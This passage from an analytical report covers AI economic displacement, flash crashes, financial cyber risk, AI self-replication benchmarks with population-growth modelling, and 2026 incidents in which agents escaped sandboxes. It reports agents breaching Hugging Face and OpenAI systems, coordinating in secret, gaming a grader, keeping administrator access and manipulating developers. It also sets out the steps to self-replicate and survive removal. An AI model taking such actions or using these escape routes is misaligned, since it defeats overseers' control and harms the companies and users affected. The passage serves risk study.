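| Unemployment benefits | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| **Total** | **−$10 billion** | **−$80 billion** |

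In the favourable case, employers pass $50 billion on to customers through lower prices, customers spend most of it, and AI suppliers spend most of their new revenue within the country. In the unfavourable case, employers cut no prices, owners save nearly all the extra profit, and more of the AI suppliers' revenue goes abroad to pay for chips.

Even the unfavourable total is only about a quarter of a percent of US output. Citrini's unemployment rate would mean about 10.6 million more people out of work than in October 2026. If they had all earned $100,000, the same arithmetic gives a shortfall of roughly $420 billion, or 1.4 percent of output. That could start a recession, but a 38 percent fall in shares would need other causes too, such as defaults or frightened workers who stop spending. The table leaves those out, along with the further losses that follow when one household's cut in spending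 reduces another's income.

Public spending is the easiest of these figures to change. An extra $40,000 in benefits for each of the 2 million workers would cost $80 billion and, if they spent all of it, would close the gap in the unfavourable case. Citrini recognises this, and in its scenario Congress argues about such payments while the crisis gets worse.

### What the jobs figures show

In Citrini's scenario, job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, but the actual figure was 7.739 million, according to AskTraders' *US Jobs Report Preview* (2026). Share prices did peak that month, as in the scenario, but mass unemployment did not cause the fall that followed.

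US unemployment was 4.1 percent in October and had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent since March, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). To reach 10.2 percent by June 2028, it would have to rise by about 0.3 percentage points a month for 20 months. That is faster than in the financial crisis, when it took 22 months to go from 5 to 10 percent.

The economy added 165,000 jobs in October, including 70,000 in professional and business services, where damage from AI should be easiest to see, but one good month is weak evidence. *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026) quotes the economist Brian Bethune, who attributes much of the recent improvement to federal spending and the midterm election campaigns. Official figures show professional and business services gaining an average of 15,000 jobs a month over the previous year, but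 the payroll company ADP found that the sector's employment had declined in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October but only 6 percent more than a year earlier. Actual layoffs fell in October, according to The Business Times' *US companies added 76,000 jobs in November* (2026), and ADP's chief economist said companies were neither hiring nor firing much.

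Low hiring matters because a company can replace people with AI without dismissing anyone, simply by leaving vacancies unfilled. This hurts people looking for a first job most. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their "Canaries" research at Stanford on young workers. They found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This gap is relative, so it can widen because exposed jobs disappear or because other jobs grow.

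Goldman Sachs economists also found that industries that use more AI now have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, a statistically significant relationship, according to Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026). The same economists attribute 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend since 2022 to data centres. Neither result proves that AI caused the difference, since companies that overhired during the pandemic may also have adopted AI early.

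The evidence supports the first step of the spiral in a few occupations and gives almost no support to the rest. Young people in entry-level jobs earn relatively little and rarely have mortgages, so their difficulties have a small effect on total spending. For the scenario to occur, well-paid people in their forties would have to face the same difficulties.

The spiral requires more capable AI than the other crashes in this section. Agents would have to do most of the work of experienced professionals, reliably and at low cost, and companies would have to reorganise around them. Even in Citrini's deliberately extreme version, the crash comes about 21 months after the essay's publication. Governments would get some warning from monthly figures on unemployment and missed loan payments, though high earners' savings would delay that warning.

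### How automated trading can crash a market in minutes

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 involved nothing that would now count as advanced AI. Markets were already falling because of fears about Greek government debt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that the crash began that afternoon in futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500.

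| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb many of the first sales, along with other buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell contracts they have just bought. Futures prices fall about 3 percent. |
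| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and end up holding only about 200 more. |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically stops trading for five seconds. Prices have fallen more than 5 percent since 2:41. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures prices soon begin to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares have switched off their systems. Some shares trade at one cent and others at $100,000. |
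| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The selling program was set to target 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 900. When the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, and said his fake orders had contributed to the crash. How much he contributed is still disputed.

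The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points but closed only about 3 percent lower. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades. A crash of this kind requires almost no AI capability, and a better selling program might well have prevented this one by detecting that buyers were gone.

### Why similar models might sell together

More capable AI could make such events larger if many funds rely on the same few models. Suppose 100 funds each place an order of about $10 million, and a buy is as likely as a sale. If *N* is the number of funds, *s* the typical size of an order and *ρ* the correlation between any two funds' orders, the typical size of the combined order is

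*s* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*)

When the funds decide independently, *ρ* is 0 and their combined order is typically about $100 million, because most purchases and sales cancel out. When they all make the same trade, *ρ* is 1 and the combined order is $1 billion. At a correlation of only 0.25, the combined order is about $507 million, so modest similarity between models can produce an order about half as large as complete uniformity would.

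Trading systems may behave alike because funds license the same model, train different models on the same data, or use the same rule for selling when prices become volatile. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about shared models and shared data in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act in ways that make one more likely.

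In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated a classic test of herding with language models in place of people. Each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier participants did. People sometimes ignore their hint and follow the crowd, but the models mostly relied on theirs. This suggests that the models might cause fewer bubbles, although instructions to pursue profit could lead them to follow the crowd.

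This result is encouraging about copying but provides little evidence about shared models, because the experiment gave participants different hints. A hundred funds that ask the same model about the same news effectively get the same hint, so they could all sell at once without copying each other.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Itay Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji, describes a different kind of coordination. Its simulated traders learned by trial and error and never communicated, but still came to trade less aggressively against each other, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. Evidently, models can behave alike without common code or instructions. It is much less clear whether they would do so in a real market with thousands of different participants.

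### Why trading halts usually keep it short

In a flash crash, prices fall because buyers have withdrawn, not because of bad news about the companies. A trading pause gives slower investors time to notice that shares are cheap, and gives trading firms that switched off their systems time to check them and return. The five-second pause in 2010 was enough to end the fall in futures.

US exchanges now have much broader trading halts. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent it ends for the day. Individual shares have their own limits, so a price can't normally fall to one cent in a few minutes. The market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. They did not prevent a bear market, because investors had good reasons to sell.

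Trading halts can also do harm. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and the missing prices made it hard to value the funds. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its share markets after a 7 percent fall. Investors rushed to sell before the limit, the markets closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the rule. Exchanges also can't halt trading in many bonds, because banks and funds trade them directly with each other.

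A trading collapse by itself is therefore likely to remain an early sign on the severity table. On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6 percent, partly because large investors had rules that made them sell more as prices fell, and no recession followed. The danger is greater if the fall forces borrowers to sell before prices recover, because a fund that sells to meet its lender's demand for cash misses the recovery even if it comes minutes later.

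### Cyberattacks on shared financial systems

A cyberattack on one bank mostly harms that bank, but an attack on a service many banks depend on, such as a payment network, a clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers, or a widely used cloud provider, could harm all of them. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 identifies the main ways the damage would spread: customers lose confidence and withdraw money, the failed service has no substitute, and institutions are closely connected.

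Banks fund part of each day's payments with money they receive that day, so a cyberattack on one bank can leave others unable to pay. If an attack stops Bank A from sending Bank B the $10 billion it owes, Bank B may be unable to pay Bank C, even though all three are solvent. Banks that see this happening hold on to their cash in case they need it, and payments then stop even between banks that weren't attacked. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* estimates that disabling any one of the five most active US banks would significantly affect 38 percent of the payment network on average.

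Central banks can usually deal with a shortage of cash. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York able to pay for government bonds but unable to deliver them to buyers and collect the money. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the bank fixed the fault. In November 2023, criminals disabled systems at the US brokerage of ICBC, a large Chinese bank, which disrupted the brokerage's trades in US government bonds. ICBC provided money, and the wider market kept working.

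Damaged records would be much worse. If a clearing house could not establish who owned what, a loan from the central bank would not fix the problem, and companies might be unable to pay wages or suppliers until somebody restored reliable data. An outage of a few hours would probably be forgotten within weeks, but one lasting several weeks could bankrupt healthy companies because they could not collect the money owed to them or pay their own debts.

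AI makes attacks cheaper and lets a small group attempt many at once, which raises the chance that several institutions fail on the same day. It also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, but a bank may need weeks to test a repair before installing it on a system that can't be switched off. AI can already break into a real company's systems, as agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Causing a systemic financial crisis would be harder, because the most important payment and clearing systems have backups, separate sites and staff who practise for failures.

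A cyberattack therefore requires much less capable AI than the displacement spiral does, but more capable software than the fixed rule that set off the flash crash. Attackers could prepare for months without anyone noticing. Once the attack began, payments could fail within hours and customers could start withdrawing their money the same day, so a central bank would have to decide whom to lend to before investigators knew what had happened.

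## What an AI system needs to copy itself and survive

Computer worms, programs that spread from one machine to another without human help, have existed for decades. A worm can be smaller than a photo file and run on almost any computer, but it can only do what its author planned. An AI system that spread the same way could work out what to do on an unfamiliar machine. However, a capable model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes and usually needs expensive chips, which makes it harder to copy and makes each copy easier for the computer's owner to notice.

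### The five requirements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) is based on four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining resources, getting a copy to run on new computers, and keeping it there. Resources can mean either computers or the money to rent them. An agent might have one without the other, so it is clearer to count them separately, which makes five requirements.

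An open-weight model can easily obtain its own weights. A closed model would normally have to break into its developer's systems, where it runs, to take them. Some closed models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, or weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At one byte each, 5 trillion weights take up 5,000 gigabytes, which would take about 11 hours to move over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An open model with 122 billion parameters takes up about 119 gigabytes and would take about 16 minutes to move over the same connection.

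The new computer must have enough memory to hold the model. If each chip has 80 gigabytes, the open model needs two chips and the closed one at least 63. An agent could rent such machines or break into someone else's. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable chips.

Once the files are on the new computer, the agent has to install the software that runs the model and start the harness, the program that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. If the copy is meant to spread further, it also needs the original instructions. This is ordinary technical work, and AI agents have become good at it.

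Renting the two chips from a cloud provider costs $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month, according to Air and colleagues. A smaller model that fits on one older chip costs $1 to $2 an hour to run, so a thousand copies would cost at least $720,000 a month. The agents would have to earn or steal that money and get past the identity checks of banks and cloud providers. Running a copy on a hacked computer avoids the rent, but the computer's owner has to pay the bill and may investigate.

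Finally, the copy has to avoid removal. Owners reinstall software, cloud providers close unpaid accounts, and a single security update can shut out every copy that relied on the same flaw.

Copying once is much easier than sustaining a population of copies because everything has to go right only once, possibly on a machine that suits the agent well. A population has to keep finding new machines after it has used up the easiest ones and defenders have learned what to look for.

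### RepliBench and the progress since 2023

RepliBench tests these capabilities separately. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, which agents attempt in a closed environment with simulated versions of services such as payment processors. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud account. In another, it fakes an identity document and a matching selfie. The family closest to real self-replication tests whether the agent can install copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy can then do the same.

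Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, passed 15 of the 20 task families, and 9 in their hardest versions, according to the abstract of *RepliBench*. A model passed if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts has a 52 percent chance of doing that. Outside a test, one failed attempt could also alert the defenders.

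The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up copies that would last. AISI expected the identity check to become much easier as image generators improved. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some models avoided tasks, for example by claiming to have finished without doing anything.

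Scores rose quickly on the 11 of the 20 families that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent.

An average of 60 percent can hide weak steps, though. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance each of obtaining computers and obtaining money, but only a 30 percent chance each of installing a copy and keeping it running. These average 60 percent, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7 percent. These figures are invented, but AISI also found that models did best at obtaining computers and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. It considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

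AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without instructions. At that time, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Air and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which models did make some attempts under special conditions, such as when researchers told a model that they would replace it. But a person who wants a self-replicating population can tell a model to spread, so the capability is dangerous even if no model ever uses it unprompted.

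### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

RepliBench could not show whether an agent could complete all the steps of replication in sequence. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. These systems already had access to the machine they were copying to, which is a large advantage.

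Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed that advantage in a study published in May 2026. Air and colleagues told each agent to break into a specific computer and install a working model with its harness. The agents had no help, and an attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The open-weight models, from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

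| Agent | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
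| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The usual figures for this study, 81 percent for Opus 4.6 and 33 percent for GPT-5.4, leave out attempts that the agent refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring capability, but the rates for all attempts better show what happened when the models received these instructions. Each figure is also based on only 36 attempts, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6 and 20 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4.

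The rise from 6 percent with Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from the steps after hacking. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 attempts, but it usually failed to move the files or get the copy to work. Opus 4.6 was much better at those later steps. The rise is good evidence that models have become better at installing and running software, but not that they can break into well-defended computers.

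Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at the first target. Its copies succeeded in 9 percent of attempts at a second, and the copies of those copies in 6 percent at a third. With only one attempt at each target, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries, though a copy in the real world could try again. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada with a single instruction and spread to computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

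### What outside experts objected to

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to soft jelly and expected much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and colleagues largely concede this. They built each target with one easy flaw and none of the defences a real company would have. They also think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips, which they did not test.

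O'Reilly also argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. These arguments are strong for the largest models and ordinary office networks. They are weaker for data centres that run AI, which have the right chips and where people constantly move large models, and they get weaker as small models improve.

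Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an AI specialist at a business school, described the result as "a worm with a planner attached", and Watkins was more worried about criminals using agents for familiar kinds of attack. They are probably right about the near term. But the two dangers overlap, because a criminal could release a worm with a planner and then lose control of it.

The 81 percent figure is also limited because, after Opus 4.6 succeeded, the new computer was running Qwen, which is worse at making the next copy. Air and colleagues treat the results for closed models as an upper estimate of what open ones will achieve as they catch up. If open models are 3 to 12 months behind, as the Singapore Consensus estimated, they would match Opus 4.6 between May 2026 and February 2027.

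### When a population grows and when it dies out

A simple model from biology shows what a population of copies would need in order to last. Let *N* be the number of copies, *b* the rate at which each copy gains a new host (a computer that runs another copy), and *d* the rate at which people remove copies. Then

d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *d*)*N*

The d's in d*N*/d*t* indicate a rate of change and are unrelated to removal. If *b* and *d* stay constant, the population after *t* days is its starting size multiplied by *e*^((*b* − *d*)*t*). It doubles every 0.693/(*b* − *d*) days if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. The table compares two cases in which copies spread equally fast but defenders remove them at different rates.

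| | Slow removal | Fast removal |
|---|---|---|
| New hosts per copy per day (*b*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Removals per copy per day (*d*) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Average life of a copy (1/*d*) | 20 days | About 8 days |
| New copies it makes in that time (*b*/*d*) | 2 | 0.83 |
| Population | Doubles in about 14 days | Halves in about 35 days |
| 100 copies after 90 days | About 9,000 | About 17 |

The agents are equally capable in both columns, so testing how well a model copies itself is not enough to show whether a population would survive.

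Even with slow removal, a single copy has a good chance of dying out, because somebody may delete it before it spreads. Call the chance that a lone copy's line eventually dies out *q*. The next thing that happens to the copy is either removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or a new copy, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). If there are two copies, both of their lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

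*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*, and the correct one is *d*/*b* when *b* is larger than *d*. With *b* at 0.10 and *d* at 0.05, a single copy's line dies out half the time, but the lines of ten independent copies all die out only about once in a thousand times. One escape that dies out is therefore weak evidence that the next will too. Someone who deliberately started ten independent copies could be almost sure that at least one line would last.

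The constant rates are the least realistic part of the model. Palisade built a public simulator that applies its measured copying times and success rates to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, a result Palisade calls an upper limit. Starting from one copy, the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at the same rate would give 169 million copies, almost certainly more than the world's suitable machines could run.

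As vulnerable hosts run out, each copy finds new ones more slowly. If there are *K* vulnerable hosts in total, *b* becomes *b*(1 − *N*/*K*), and the population levels off at *K*(1 − *d*/*b*). With 10,000 vulnerable hosts and slow removal, it would settle at about 5,000 copies. Defenders could reduce that number by repairing some hosts, but in this model they would have to push *d* above *b* to eliminate the copies.

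Real values for *b* and *d* are hard to find. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes needed to make a copy with the median of ten days companies take to detect an intrusion. If owners removed every copy as soon as they detected it, a ten-day median would put *d* at about 0.07 a day, and the population would grow as long as each copy gained a new host at least every two weeks. Since copying takes an hour or less, *b* depends mostly on how long it takes to find a host and break in. But the ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and owners might be quicker to notice a program using their most expensive chips day and night.

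### What METR expected to matter, and what has changed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an early analysis of this problem in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues, it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. These abilities correspond to the two rates in the population model, because resources limit *b* and shutdowns determine *d*. An agent that can copy itself but can't acquire resources or evade shutdown will at most fill the computers it already has.

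If copies have to rent their computers, money limits their growth. More copies need more income, and the fraud or other work that earns it gives banks, cloud providers and police more to notice. The Palisade study suggests that copies could avoid this limit by breaking into computers, in which case their growth would depend more on the supply of vulnerable machines than on money.

That supply would be much larger if the model could run on household devices. In a study published on October 12, 2026, Anthropic researchers tested this by splitting a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran, though slowly, as Nolan describes. A 9-billion-parameter model ran on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

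Anthropic separately tested whether models could spread between such devices, using eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence. Anthropic estimated from past progress that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. It also found that small models improved when they left notes for later copies. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. If that happened outside a test, *b* would increase as the population spread.

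Anthropic expects such a population to double every few days. That is slow for a worm, but at three days per doubling, 100 infected devices would become a million in about 40 days if there were enough targets. Removal could also be slow, since few people check what software is running on their televisions. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic was concerned that there would be no central point from which to switch the copies off.

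Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that Anthropic had designed the experiment to succeed. He pointed out that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. As a criticism of the headline, this is fair, because nobody showed a small model spreading between real household devices. The missing password matters most, because having to get past one would lower *b* on any properly secured device. However, many cheap devices are badly secured, so this obstacle could be smaller in practice than it would be in a company.

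In a 2026 study, METR predicted that rogue deployments (AI agents running without authorisation) would plausibly become substantially more robust within months, according to Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. Meanwhile, the largest laboratories have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously, but downgraded this requirement to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed self-replication from its capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so a model's ability to copy itself no longer delays its release.

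## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In the laboratory tests of self-replication, researchers built easy targets and told agents to spread. During 2026, agents also broke into real companies' systems without being told to, and these break-ins are better evidence of what agents can do against working defences. Many of the agents were taking security tests at the time, on computers that their developers believed were cut off from the internet.

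### How the Hugging Face attack unfolded

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up.

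Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines their dates with those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

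| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | During training, agents start leaving each other notes on a shared download server and reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team sees some of this. |
| June 26 and 27 | Agents gain administrator access to the server. An alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue. |
| July 4 to 7 | The agents' activity makes the server fail. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes, and restarts its tests. |
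| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online and shares them. |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 12 | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of servers. At about 01:30 UTC, many of the agents stop at once. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
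| July 13 to 19 | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems and gain full control of a research cluster. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 to 21 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and announces its involvement. |

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The company's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days because it starts with the preparations on July 9.

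Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how their answers would be graded, not to steal the test's solutions, as Hugging Face had inferred. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks.

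When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but they continued.

The attack had mostly faded before Hugging Face stopped it. All 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as its main coordinators had stopped by early on July 12. The investigators don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended the agents' runs, so it is hard to say how far the agents would have got if they had run for another day.

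### What the attack damaged and who noticed

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process users' datasets. They took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data to public pages. They went from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They could have done far more damage with that access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

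This partly answers the objection that Palisade's targets had none of a real company's defences, because Hugging Face had monitoring and the agents still got in. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company removed the agents in much less than the usual ten days. Better tools could have made the response even faster. According to Forrester, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

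OpenAI was much slower. Its agents first reached the internet in May, 54 days before the alert that led to their discovery, and in July they had been on it for 11 days before that alert. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI called again to say that its own agents were involved. Tom's Hardware also cites Reuters, which attributed the delay to OpenAI testing several models at once and having records too large for anyone to easily spot one misbehaving agent.

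That explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the people who handled the July 5 alert did not understand the significance of the message board, and more alerts would not have helped much unless someone connected them.

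Cleaning up also took time, even on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests shortly after the July 19 alert and reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything that used the research model's family. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version.

The independent investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not study the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

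### The other incidents

Most of the cases in the next table come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The Tencent case comes from a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, and the Hindustan Times describes the November case and gives details of the Anthropic case. The Associated Press mostly gives the dates when cases became public, so the delays are upper limits on the time to discovery.

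| When it happened | Whose model | What happened | Reported harm | Days until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Google | Gemini broke into three companies during a security test | Access to their systems | At most 110 to 140 |
| June 18 | OpenAI | An agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | No access to personal information | At most 98 |
| Disclosed July to September | Anthropic | In four cases, models under test reached real systems | Models read or downloaded user data and deleted records; real systems installed a malicious package | Not reported |
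| Disclosed August 5 | Meta | A Muse model reached the internet during a security test and hacked a company | Access to its systems | Not reported |
| July 18 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder on a police website | None; the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police | At most 83 |
| Summer | Anthropic and OpenAI | In AISI's tests, models tried to manipulate people | Pressure on real software developers | Not reported |
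| Not reported | Outside models that were being evaluated on Tencent's cloud | Agents tried to get past the protections of a map service | No sign of access to private systems | Not reported |
| A few weeks before November 18 | OpenAI | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider | None; it never ran them | At most a few weeks |

Several of these cases are related, so counting each one as separate evidence that models are becoming harder to control would exaggerate the trend. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies' systems. A spokesperson said that the Meta case involved the same faulty test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

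The Tencent agents had the especially harmless task of finding out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. A group of volunteers, most of whom had met at a hackathon, discovered the agents, and Tencent then confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of other companies' models.

The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about 340 in a month, so the table contains only a small selection. The increase since March is small, and publicity about Hugging Face could explain all of it by leading people to report events they would have ignored in spring.

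### Whether anything copied itself or resisted removal

None of the accounts describes a model copying its own weights. At Hugging Face, the agents left a small program on the servers that carried out their instructions, while the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's chips. Anthropic's Mythos 5 released a malicious package that ran on other people's computers, but that was also ordinary software. Under the severity table, a serious event on the self-replication route requires an unauthorised copy at large, so none of the incidents qualifies. Strictly, they don't match the early sign either, which is a model copying itself in a test. All of them would probably count as deviation, the lowest degree on Apollo Research's scale for loss of control.

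The agents at OpenAI came closest to sustaining themselves. They were back on the internet within days of the clean-up on July 5. On July 19, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using keys that earlier agents had left behind, so access can outlast the agents that obtained it. The agents were still far from being a self-sustaining population, because OpenAI supplied all the computing power and kept starting new ones.

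There is little evidence that the agents resisted removal. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some agents assumed there was a technical fault and waited. However, agents created administrator accounts for themselves at OpenAI, and responders removed 22 of these on July 20.

Mythos 5 was more persistent in the AISI tests, making 17 of the 19 recorded attempts to manipulate people. It invented identities to press a developer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to divert the model from this attack, even by telling it the people were real. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an attack on a real system but failed.

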